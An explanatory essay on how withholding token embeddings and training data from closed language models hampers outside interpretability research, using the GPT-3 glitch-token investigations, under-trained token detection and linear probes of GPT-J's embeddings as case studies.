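# How unreleased embeddings and training data limit outside interpretability research on closed AI models

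## What closed models keep private, and the argument that this hinders research

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word piece in its vocabulary is to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies that make them let anyone send text and get text back, but they keep the models on their own servers and do not publish the training data, which is the text the models learned from. Some researchers argue that this keeps outsiders from finding out why the models behave as they do. The two missing items that matter most here are the training data and the token embedding matrix, a table that converts each word or word piece into numbers the model can process.

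### From text to the next token

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words, word pieces or symbols) and looks up each token's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers are only labels, and their size has no meaning.

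The embedding matrix, *E*, replaces each label with a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the model can add and multiply. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's hidden width. For the textbook phrase, the model takes rows 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 and stacks them. The lookup can also be written as a multiplication. If *x* is a row as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in position 5 and zeros elsewhere, then *xE* is row 5 of the matrix. Training adjusts the entries along with the model's other parameters, so each row comes to hold whatever information about its token helped the model predict text.

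Someone who asks a company for an embedding matrix is asking for much less than the whole model. GPT-J, whose files anyone can download, is an example. Its model card, in a revision by EricHallahan, lists 6,053,381,344 parameters, a hidden width of 4,096 and 50,257 usable tokens. Multiplying the width by the number of tokens gives about 206 million numbers in the matrix, or 3.4 per cent of the model. (The matrix in the file has 50,400 rows, but the tokenizer never uses 143 of them.) At two bytes a number, the matrix would take up roughly 400 megabytes.

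A row of the matrix carries no context. The token "bank" has the same row in a sentence about a pond as in a sentence about a loan. Context comes from a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, each of which does two things to the vector at a given position. An attention step compares that vector with the ones at earlier positions and adds in a weighted mixture of them, and a small network then transforms the result and adds its own output. Without the learned weightings that real models use, Jurafsky and Martin's attention step is

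*a*ᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ, summed over all positions *j* ≤ *i*,

where *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j* and the weights αᵢⱼ come from the dot products *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ, rescaled to sum to 1. The vector that leaves a layer is a hidden state. It has *d* entries, just like the row that went in, but it now depends on everything in the text up to that point. Four tokens of text passing through GPT-J produce 112 hidden states, about 459,000 numbers in all, and a different text produces different ones.

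At the top of the stack sits another table, the unembedding matrix *U*, with one column for every token. It turns the last hidden state *h* into a score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*u* = *hU*,  *p*ₖ = exp(*u*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

The entries of *u* are the logits. The logarithms of the *p*ₖ are the log-probabilities, which some companies return with a model's answers. The system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

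Many models use the same table for input and output, so *U* is *E* transposed. Jurafsky and Martin call this weight tying and describe it as the more common design. GPT-J does not tie its weights; tying is off in the default GPT-J settings of EasyDeL, a software library that can run the model. Its two tables are the same size and together make up nearly 7 per cent of its parameters. Tying affects how much outsiders can learn about a closed model's embeddings from its outputs, which come directly from the unembedding matrix. If the weights are tied, recovering that matrix also reveals the embedding matrix. Otherwise the input table remains hidden, because all of the model's layers lie between it and the unembedding matrix.

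### Three things called embeddings

People use the word "embedding" for three different objects, which confuses the debate about closed models. The first is a row of the embedding matrix. Each token has exactly one row, which stays the same from text to text once training ends. The second is a hidden state, also called a contextual embedding, which exists only while the model is processing a particular text. The third is a text-embedding vector, which companies sell as a separate product.

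OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* documents a product that takes a customer's text, up to 8,192 tokens long, and returns a single vector for the whole text. The vector has 1,536 numbers with the model text-embedding-3-small and 3,072 with text-embedding-3-large. Texts on related subjects get vectors that are close together, so customers use them for search, for grouping documents and for recommendations. Customers can shorten a vector from the larger model to 256 numbers, and it still scores higher on a common benchmark than the full vector from OpenAI's older model. A row of GPT-J's embedding matrix can't be shortened this way, because the model's first layer requires all 4,096 entries.

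In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Embeddings for tokens used by GPT models?*, a user wanted to see the vectors that a GPT model uses for its tokens. The user guessed that OpenAI would not release them because they are a valuable part of what the model learns, and asked what the embeddings service was returning and how it related to GPT. Someone replied that the latest GPT models are private, that the service does not transmit their internal arrays, and that the whole thing is a black box. The same person suggested, for fun, sending every token through the embeddings service and collecting the results in a table. The table would have one row per token, like an embedding matrix, but the rows would come from a different model, so what a researcher learned from them might not hold for GPT.

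Specialists have also confused token embeddings with the text-embedding vectors that OpenAI sells. One of the researchers who reported the glitch tokens (tokens that make a model behave oddly), writing on the Alignment Forum as jessica mary, linked to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* as evidence that token embeddings all have length 1, and remarked that the embeddings one could download and inspect did not. The FAQ does give a length of 1, but for the text-embedding vectors. Another participant noticed the error, and the researchers agreed to correct their post. The error was easy to make, and it had some bearing on the work because if every row of an embedding matrix had length 1, a researcher could learn nothing about a token from the length of its row.

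### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A model's weights are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they include the embedding matrix. Outsiders can query a closed-weight model, but the company keeps its weights private. Anyone can download the weights and tokenizer of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Finlayson's (2026) university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, lists OLMo and Pythia as fully open, Llama and Mistral as open-weight, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as closed. Open-weight models include large, recent systems such as Kimi K3, which its maker, Moonshot, places slightly behind the best closed models overall and ahead of some of them on particular tasks (CBS News, 2026,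 *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

Training data is a separate category because it is not in the model's files. It consists of web pages, books, code and other text, and the material companies later use to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. A company can publish all of a model's weights and still keep all the training data private, as the makers of Llama and Mistral do.

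Closed models also differ in how much they withhold. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) starts with the strictest case, a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. The paper notes that some companies do return probabilities for the text their models generate. But its authors know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that has offered the full distribution over next tokens or the probability of a token the user chooses, and of none that provides hidden states. In one of their examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher could check whether it gives "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible, but the model's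 top answer doesn't show this.

However, the tokenizer is sometimes public when nothing else is. OpenAI publishes one called tiktoken, and GPT-J uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2 and GPT-3. An outsider can therefore list every token in GPT-3's vocabulary without seeing any of the tokens' embedding vectors.

Interpretability researchers want access to this material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their aim as understanding what models learn and why they behave as they do, instead of only observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside the network for the mechanisms that produce a behaviour. One simple technique they use is the logit lens. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the last hidden state. With the logit lens, a researcher also applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives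 the model's best guess at the next word at each layer. In an example from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", and its guess changes through the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet". The calculation takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, but nobody can do it without the hidden states and the unembedding matrix.

### The argument in four premises

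When companies are said to "refuse" to release embeddings or data, they are usually following a standing policy rather than turning down a researcher's request. The company does not publish the item, the interface offers no way to request it, and outsiders assume the answer is no, as the person on the OpenAI forum did before anyone had replied. As a result, a company rarely has to explain why it withholds a particular embedding table or dataset, and critics have to infer its reasons from what it has said about secrecy in general.

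The claim that such policies hinder research is easier to examine as an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers can answer some questions about a model only from its own embeddings or its own training data.
2. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the embeddings or the data from what the company lets them see.
3. Other models, whose embeddings or data are public, cannot stand in for the closed one.
4. Some form of access would meet the companies' reasons for withholding.

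Withholding is a real obstacle to answering a question only if premises 1 to 3 all hold for that question. A researcher who can recover the table from outside, or learn the same thing from GPT-J, can still get the answer, though less quickly and conveniently. Premise 4 is needed because withholding could be a real obstacle and still be justified.

Michaelov and colleagues come close to asserting premise 1. They argue that closed models cannot support research in mechanistic interpretability, though secrecy does no harm when a model is used to show that a task is possible or to produce a mathematical proof that people then check. Their conclusion about interpretability is weaker support for premise 1 than it seems, because it follows almost directly from a definition on which closed models emit only text. It also concerns closed weights as a whole. Someone who had only a company's embedding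 matrix could study the tokens' vectors but could not run the logit lens, which also requires hidden states. Supporting premise 1 therefore requires questions that researchers could answer only if they had the embedding matrix or the data.

Researchers also need to know which model they are studying. Companies replace their models often and sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues mention a study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers in March 2023 and again in June, after updates; the scores shifted by as much as 60%. A chat product may also add hidden instructions, filters and web search to the model, any of which could be responsible for a given answer. An embedding matrix would help to explain an answer only if the researcher knew that the matrix came from the version that was used, and that the answer was due to the model rather than to these additions.

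How far premise 2 holds depends partly on what the interface returns. Log-probabilities are computed from the unembedding matrix by a known formula, so they carry some information about it, while plain text carries far less. But a high probability is weak evidence that a sentence was in the training data, because a good model assigns high probability to any plausible sentence, as Finlayson points out.

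Premise 3 depends on what the researcher wants to know. The forum user who called GPT a black box also advised looking at open transformer models and piecing together theories from those. That is sound advice for someone curious about how language models work in general, and a fully open model may even be better to study. It helps much less when someone wants to know why one product, with hundreds of millions of users, gave a particular answer. Michaelov and colleagues also rate open-weight models as only sometimes sufficient for mechanistic work, because some questions require training data or code that an open-weight release leaves out. For questions about data, only the few fully open models can stand in for closed ones.

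The reasons on Finlayson's list are money, liability, security and safety, and it would be surprising if a single arrangement addressed them all. "Access" can mean published files, richer outputs, weights that a neutral third party holds for approved auditors, or outside assessors working within the company. OpenAI announced an arrangement of the last kind in November 2026, with four outside research organisations, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps control over much of what some of them may see and whom they may talk to. Premise 4 supports the argument only if some form of access satisfies the company and is also broad enough to settle the researcher's question.

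## The GPT-3 glitch tokens: an inquiry that stopped for want of the embeddings

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, studied the embedding matrices of models that anyone can download and found a set of tokens that GPT-3 seemed unable to repeat. They wanted to look up the same tokens in GPT-3's own matrix but couldn't because OpenAI had never published it. The episode is a good test of premise 1 because the researchers said exactly which question they had to drop.

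### Odd tokens near the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins began by running k-means clustering on the embedding matrices of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each centred on the average of its members. Most groups contained words with related meanings. But the token closest to a group's centre was often a strange string such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), and the same few strings were closest to the centres of many groups.

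Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, guessed that these were the tokens closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. If *e*ᵢ is the row for token *i* and *V* is the number of tokens, the centroid and a token's distance from it are

*c* = (1/*V*) Σ *e*ⱼ,  *d*ᵢ = ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*‖

The guess was right for GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centroid and the average token lies 1.003 from it. It was also right for GPT2-small, though less neatly, because "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", which look like code from a shopping site, are among its farthest tokens. The guess was wrong for GPT2-xl, where the tokens nearest the centroid are common ones like " It", " That" and the full stop, and the odd tokens are farthest away. For instance, "embedreportprint" is 0.063 from the centroid in GPT-J but 3.329 from it in GPT2-xl, where the average is 1.838.

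Geometry explains why the odd tokens kept appearing in GPT-J's clusters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. Two ordinary GPT-J tokens, each at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, are therefore about √2 (1.41) apart, but a token at the centroid is only about 1 from both. It is closer to almost every token than those tokens are to one another. One of the post's readers recognised this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data.

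The usual explanation for why the odd tokens are at the centroid is that they are under-trained, meaning that the text used to build the vocabulary contained these strings but the text used to train the models rarely or never did. Six of them are the usernames of people who counted upwards together on a Reddit forum. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the rows for such tokens might have stayed close to their random starting values.

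GPT-J's embedding matrix is public, so outsiders can check this. Watkins later reported that the centroid is about 1.7 from the origin. Any token embedding within 0.063 of the centroid must therefore have a length of about 1.7, and any two such embeddings must be within 0.13 of each other. Independent random vectors of that length would be about 2.4 apart. So the odd tokens can't have stayed where random initialisation put them, unless they all started near one point or something later shifted them all by the same amount. This check requires only two published distances and a little arithmetic, but nobody outside OpenAI could do it for GPT-3 because that model's embeddings were not released.

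### What happened in GPT-3

Rumbelow and Watkins then typed the odd tokens into OpenAI's models. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They did most of their testing on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, using twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token, to 0, so that it should always pick the most likely one. For "StreamerBot" the model returned "You're a jerk." When Watkins asked it to repeat " petertodd" immediately, it spelled out in hyphenated capitals that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

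Their search found 374 problematic tokens. They judged 241 to be "merely confused", mostly fragments of ordinary words that the models had difficulty producing in isolation, and 133 to be "truly weird". They described the search as ad hoc and their definition of weird as fuzzy, so 133 is best taken as a rough figure.

They also returned to the open models to check whether the same thing happened there. Those models had not been trained to follow instructions, so simply asking them to repeat a string almost never worked. Instead, each prompt showed three strings with their correct copies, followed by a fourth for the model to copy.

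| Model | Where the odd tokens lie | Odd tokens repeated (of 85) | English words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | many nearest the centroid | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | farthest from the centroid | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | nearest the centroid | 17 | 100 | 100 |

All three models had trouble with the odd tokens, and the results on nonsense strings show that unfamiliarity to a human reader was not the cause. GPT2-xl did much better than GPT-J, a far bigger model, which led Rumbelow and Watkins to suggest that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat. Three models that also differ in size and training are too few to establish this. A reader pointed out that GPT-J is the only one of the three that does not tie its embedding and unembedding matrices, which might by itself make rare tokens harder to repeat. GPT2-small does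 tie them and scored about the same as GPT-J, but it was also the weakest of the three on ordinary words. Even for these open models, the embeddings were not enough to separate the possibilities, and the researchers also wanted checkpoints from the models' training and more information about how GPT2-xl's training differed.

When the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta failed to repeat an odd token, it often produced " newcom" instead, sometimes inside another word, as in "You are a newcommer". Rumbelow and Watkins ran many thousands of completions, using 133 tokens and twelve wordings of the request, and estimated that " newcom" occurred in about 15 per cent of them. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, but much less often. The token " newcom" is an ordinary piece of the word "newcomer" that GPT models repeat without trouble, so the effect was not due to " newcom"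 being a glitch token itself. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this effect when the researchers gave them the same odd tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that " newcom" and the other fragments held "privileged positions" in GPT-3's embedding space, though they said they were not sure what this would mean. They wrote that they could not explore the idea because the embedding data was not public.

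They also took the absence of the effect in GPT-2 and GPT-J as a sign that it came from the way GPT-3 embeds its tokens. But GPT-3 is much larger than either model, and davinci-instruct-beta had instruction training that the open models lacked. Any of these differences could have produced " newcom".

A reader proposed a different explanation based on stemming, in which search engine software trims the endings from words. Stemming would turn "newcomer" into "newcom" and "volunteer" into "volunte", and the training data might have included stemmed text. The reply was that this could explain why such fragments exist as tokens, but not why GPT-3 produced them in place of the odd ones. Checking whether GPT-3 had learned from stemmed text would have required its training data, which was also private.

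### The withdrawal of GPT-3 and the appeal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire its older models the following January. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* explained that the company was investing more in its chat interface, which by then accounted for 97 per cent of customers' use of its GPT models, and needed to make better use of its computing capacity. It did not mention glitch tokens. The models to be retired included the original davinci model, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, all of which Watkins was studying. OpenAI's *PSA* (2023), posted a week before the deadline, repeated that the models would be inaccessible after 4 January 2024. Microsoft's *Legacy models* says that customers who had already set up GPT-3 models on Microsoft's own cloud service could keep using them until 14 June.

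Watkins decided to record his most striking results before the deadline, partly because someone online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made them up. When he reran the old prompts, some of the answers had changed. Early in 2023, asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "?????-?????-" had produced the same obscene insult every time. By late December, the model repeated the string correctly in 97 runs out of 100 and produced the insult in the other three. The " petertodd" sentence still began with nothing being fair, but then continued differently. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had demonstrated the insult on YouTube, so there was independent evidence of the earlier behaviour.

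Watkins (2024), in *' petertodd''s last stand*, concluded that OpenAI had trained the model further at some point in 2023. A reader suggested that a change in hardware or software could also be responsible, and the estimated probabilities are consistent with that. Where the " petertodd" sentence began to differ, the two most likely next letters had estimated probabilities of 0.272 and 0.264. Another reader had noticed that OpenAI's log-probabilities varied slightly between calls with identical prompts. When the top two choices are that close, a small numerical difference is enough to reverse their order and change the rest of the sentence.

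By then Watkins had also found a pattern involving " petertodd" and another odd token, " Leilan". The first comes from the name of Peter Todd, a cryptocurrency developer, and the second from a character in a mobile game. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times. Only twelve of the poems mentioned " petertodd", while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan". He proposed that GPT-3 had learned something like a malevolent trickster and a mother goddess from its training text, and that each corresponded to a direction in its embedding space. He suggested that these two little-trained tokens happened to point along those directions.

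Watkins called this hypothesis vague and allowed that he might be seeing patterns that weren't there. A reader of the 2023 post had already shown how easily that can happen. He told GPT-3 that a list of odd tokens was a coded language, asked what its inventor might say, and got a speech by a "powerful being". The same prompt without any tokens produced a speech by a "sentient being", so the wording alone was evidently enough to produce that kind of answer. The reader's control does not explain the poems, though, because those requests mentioned no hidden being and the substitutions were so lopsided.

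Watkins appealed to OpenAI to keep GPT-3 available to researchers and to release its token embeddings. If keeping the service running was unrealistic, he said, the embeddings alone would still be extremely useful. He had been training linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings and feeding that model invented token vectors, and he wanted to try both on GPT-3. He would also have welcomed the remaining parameters and the training checkpoints, but thought he could probably make some progress without them. He argued that GPT-2 and GPT-J were not deep enough to show the strangest effects reliably, and that the base version of GPT-4, before its training as an assistant, was unavailable.

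One reader told Watkins to stop asking OpenAI for more time and switch to an open model such as Llama 2 70B, whose weights would not change in the middle of a project. The reader thought begging OpenAI was not sustainable, even if it worked once more. With Llama, Watkins could make his own glitch tokens, either by feeding the model random noise in place of a token's vector or by adding a token to the vocabulary and never training it. The reader said he could also use Llama to study how models learn to spell, another of his interests.

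Anyone who wants to know how a model handles an untrained token would do better to follow this advice than to wait for OpenAI. A researcher who adds a token knows exactly how much training it has had, whereas the history of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is largely guesswork. Watkins's case for GPT-3 is also weaker than it first seems, because he compared it with GPT-2 and GPT-J, both much smaller than Llama 2 70B. But a new token in Llama can't explain why GPT-3 kept producing " newcom". It would also lack the history of " petertodd". In Watkins's account, online attacks on Peter Todd may have pushed that token's vector towards villainy.

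OpenAI does not appear to have answered, either in the discussion under Watkins's post in the months after he published it or by releasing any GPT-3 weights since. When the company published its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, its *Open weights and AI for all* listed Whisper, GPT-2 and CLIP as earlier open releases, but not GPT-3. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* likewise dated the company's previous open language model to GPT-2 in 2019. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing a model of roughly GPT-3's capability that could run on consumer hardware. But that would have been a new model with its own embeddings, so it would not have helped with " newcom".

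The official replacements did not help either. After the shutdown, Watkins sent his " Leilan" prompts to GPT-3.5 models, which use a different tokenizer, and the character that had emerged in GPT-3 lost its coherence. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the replacements themselves, davinci-002 (for the base model) and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (for davinci-instruct-beta).

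### What GPT-3's embeddings would have settled

With the embedding matrix, Rumbelow and Watkins could have compared " newcom" with a few hundred ordinary tokens by distance from the centroid, vector length, and closeness to the 133 weird tokens. If it looked unremarkable on all three, the idea that it holds a privileged position in the input embeddings would be very weak. If it stood out, and "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" stood out less, in line with how often they appeared, the idea would have good support.

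The comparison group would have been essential, as their work on the open models had shown. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, they found many of the odd tokens among the nearest neighbours of " newcom", "senal" and "slaught". Almost every other token they then tried had a similar list, so what had looked like a discovery was not specific to those three. They would also have had to decide in advance what counted as privileged, because a matrix with thousands of columns allows so many measurements that any token is bound to be unusual on some of them.

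The matrix might also have shown why GPT-3 could not repeat certain tokens. Let *w*ₖ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token *k*, and suppose that one token's column is a weighted average of the others, *w*₀ = Σ *a*ₖ*w*ₖ, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For any final hidden state *h*, that token's logit is

*h* · *w*₀ = Σ *a*ₖ (*h* · *w*ₖ)

In a model that adds no separate constant to each logit, a token whose unembedding vector is an average of other tokens' vectors can never be the clear first choice, whatever the preceding layers do, because its logit is the same average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them. Someone with the unembedding matrix could check every token in the vocabulary for this. The input matrix that Watkins asked for would be enough only if GPT-3 uses the same matrix for input and output. The change in "?????-?????-" during 2023 does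 not show whether that token had this limitation, because a model can also write a string using several smaller tokens.

Explaining why an odd token led to " newcom" is harder. Even if " newcom" had an unusual position among the embeddings, a researcher would still need the hidden states to trace how the layers got there from, say, " TheNitrome". A single copy of the embedding matrix, released in January 2024, also could not show what had changed during 2023. A researcher would need copies from before and after the changes, and the two would be identical if OpenAI had adjusted only other parameters.

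The choice of which matrix to release would also matter. The " newcom" results came from davinci-instruct-beta and the " petertodd" poems from text-davinci-003, but Watkins asked for GPT-3's embeddings as if there were one set. Both models had been trained further than the base model, which may have altered their embeddings. If instruction training caused the " newcom" results, the base model's matrix might have shown nothing unusual.

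Outsiders could have tested that last possibility without any embeddings. They could have given the original davinci model the odd tokens in the same copying format that Rumbelow and Watkins used on GPT-2 and GPT-J, and counted how often it returned " newcom". This required only ordinary paid access, which OpenAI ended on 4 January 2024.

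## Questions that need the embedding matrix

A copy of GPT-3's embedding matrix would have shown where " newcom" lies among the other tokens, but not how an odd token led the model to produce that token. Researchers can answer some questions about language models with the matrix alone. Other questions also require the hidden states that the model computes for a particular text, and some require all the weights because the researcher has to alter something inside the model and run it again.

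| Material | What a researcher can find out with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Which tokens are probably under-trained; what a token's vector encodes, such as its first letter | Whether the model uses what the vector encodes |
| Unembedding matrix and the hidden states for a text | Which next token each layer favours for that text | Whether a different hidden state would have changed the answer |
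| All the weights | Whether changing a vector changes the answer; how the model responds to a vector that belongs to no token | Why training produced these vectors |

Releasing only the embedding matrix would help outsiders with just the first row, and even there they can sometimes manage without it. Premise 1 looks plausible for every row because each involves at least one of the model's two token tables.

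### Under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found their odd tokens by accident. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens systematically in 24 models with public weights. They first converted each token to text and tokenized that text again. If a different token came out, ordinary text could never produce the original. They excluded these unreachable tokens, along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind is suitable for automatic test prompts.

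Next they use the embeddings to compute an indicator for each remaining token. If the model has separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the token's input row. Training changes that row when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the only thing that affects it is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. So the row of a token that never appears either stays at its initial value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero.

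Length is a poor guide if the model uses one table for both purposes, because every training step then adjusts the rows of all the tokens, including absent ones. But tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take some tokens that they already know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their rows to get a reference vector *u*. The indicator for token *i* is its cosine distance from *u*,

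1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖),

which is close to 0 when the two vectors point the same way.

Finally, they rank the tokens by the indicator and test the most suspicious 2 per cent on the running model. They use three repetitive prompts, one of which shows the token copied over and over, and record the highest probability the model gives to producing it again. If that probability is below 1 per cent, they count the token as confirmed.

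Rumbelow and Watkins had looked at distance from the centroid rather than length. The two measures can pick out different tokens, as in this invented vocabulary of five tokens with two-dimensional vectors:

| Token | Vector | Length | Distance from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 3.16 |
| dog | (4, 5) | 6.40 | 3.61 |
| run | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| the | (0, −2) | 2.00 | 4.47 |
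| qzx | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.00 |

The first entries and the second entries each add up to 10, so the centroid is (10/5, 10/5) = (2, 2). The distance from "qzx" to the centroid is √((2 − 2)² + (1 − 2)²) = 1, by far the smallest in the table. But the shortest vector is that of "the", which happens to lie on the same side of the centroid as the origin.

In GPT-J the two measures nearly agree. In 4,096 dimensions, the line from the centroid to a token is usually nearly perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid. By Pythagoras, a token at distance *d* from the centroid then has a length of about √(1.72² + *d*²), which is 1.99 for an ordinary token, with *d* close to 1, and 1.72 for a token at the centroid. Consistent with this, Watkins's *Mapping the semantic void* (2023) reports an average length of about 2. The odd tokens near GPT-J's centroid are therefore also among its shortest,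 although their length is well above zero.

Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained 200 of the 999 tokens they tested in GPT-J, 67 of 999 in GPT2-xl and 462 of 2,540 in Llama 3 70B. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary. They were most common in models whose developers had reused a large tokenizer but trained on different text. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 14. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary, so a list of under-trained tokens from one model is only a rough guide to another.

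OLMo provided the best test of the method because its training data is public, and with it the number of times each token appeared. The indicators followed those counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran their prompts on 49,575 of OLMo's tokens. The model failed on 191, and the 993 tokens with the shortest rows included 175 of these. The ranking had missed only 16. But OLMo could produce the other 818 tokens on the shortlist, so someone with nothing but the matrix would have a list on which most of the tokens passed the test. (Some of them may still cause trouble, since the 1 per cent threshold is strict.)

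It also helps to know how the developers trained the model. An early version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output table instead. Researchers also can't tell from the matrix how a strange string got into the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to a single document that illustrates maximum variable lengths in Java, but only because the developers had published the tokenizer's training data.

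Land and Bartolo could not apply the method directly to closed models because it requires weights. Instead, they asked those models to copy a list of made-up passwords that contained suspect strings. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the suspects came from several open models that share their public tokenizer, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Claude 2, they searched the tokenizer Anthropic had published for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, because the procedure that builds a vocabulary often leaves such fragments behind. Some of these fragments caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

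This makes under-trained tokens a weaker example for premise 1 than they seem. GPT-3's vocabulary is public, so an outsider could have prompted the model to repeat all 50,257 tokens, much as Land and Bartolo did with OLMo. That would have been slower than sorting the embedding matrix's rows by length, but it would have found the tokens GPT-3 couldn't repeat. The matrix would also have provided an estimate of how often each of the other tokens appeared in GPT-3's training data. If the tokenizer is private, the matrix is much less useful because outsiders don't know which string each row represents.

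### What a token's vector encodes

Prompts can show that a model is able to spell a word, but a researcher needs the embedding matrix to tell whether the token's vector already contains the spelling or whether later layers supply it.

The simplest approach is to plot the vectors. In *Investigating Knowledge Closure of Large Language Models via Token Embeddings*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues reduced the embedding matrices of three open models to two dimensions. Capitalised words formed clusters in Llemma-7B and numbers formed one in Pythia-6.9B, but toxic words did not cluster in Mistral-7B. The missing cluster is only weak evidence that toxic words are not grouped in the full space, because a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve most of the distances between vectors with thousands of dimensions. Dey and colleagues also found that random strings of tokens often led Mistral-7B to produce toxic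 words, but they had to run the model to learn this.

Spelling is a harder case, because a model receives token numbers, not letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes adding up to 16 bytes of a token's spelling to its vector. Ordinary models have to infer spelling from the text. Watkins and Joseph Bloom investigated whether GPT-J had done so and published the results under their initials.

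MW and JB, in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter. Each probe has 4,096 weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, which it learns from examples. It classifies a token with vector *x* as starting with its letter if

*x* · *w* + *b* > 0.

Each probe's weights form a vector in the embedding space, which gives its letter a direction. To guess a token's first letter, MW and JB compared its vector with all 26 directions and picked the one at the smallest angle. The guess was right for about 98.7 per cent of the 46,893 tokens that consist of ordinary letters, a result that Watkins later summarised as over 97 per cent. The 2,132 tokens most closely aligned with the S direction all began with S. GPT-J itself, given two examples and asked for the first letter of a third string, was right for about 96.7 per cent of tokens. The probes' higher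 score is slightly inflated because it includes the tokens they were trained on.

A score like this is good evidence that the matrix contains first letters in a form that a single weighted sum can extract, but not that GPT-J uses them. The probes were trained on the right answers, and GPT-J's own layers may compute nothing resembling that sum. Barez and colleagues do not treat a probe as mechanistic evidence unless a causal intervention supports it, which here means changing the vector and checking whether the model's answer changes.

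MW and JB did this by subtracting some of the correct letter's direction. If *ŵ* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered vector is

*e*′ = *e* − *k*(*e* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*.

With *k* = 1, *e*′ has no component left along the letter's direction, and the probe no longer classifies the token as starting with that letter. But GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5 per cent of a sample of just over 1,000 tokens, hardly fewer than before. Most token embeddings point slightly away from the directions of the 25 wrong letters, so even a vector at right angles to the correct direction is often closer to it than to any other, which may explain the result. Choosing the letter whose direction makes the smallest angle with *e*′ still gave the right answer for 74.4 per cent of tokens.

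With *k* = 2, the vector points away from the correct letter, and GPT-J got 25.2 per cent of first letters wrong. In 91 per cent of those errors, its answer was another letter from the same token, usually the second. MW and JB also added a letter's direction to a vector. After they scaled the directions to equal length, GPT-J gave the added letter as the first letter in 98 per cent of trials.

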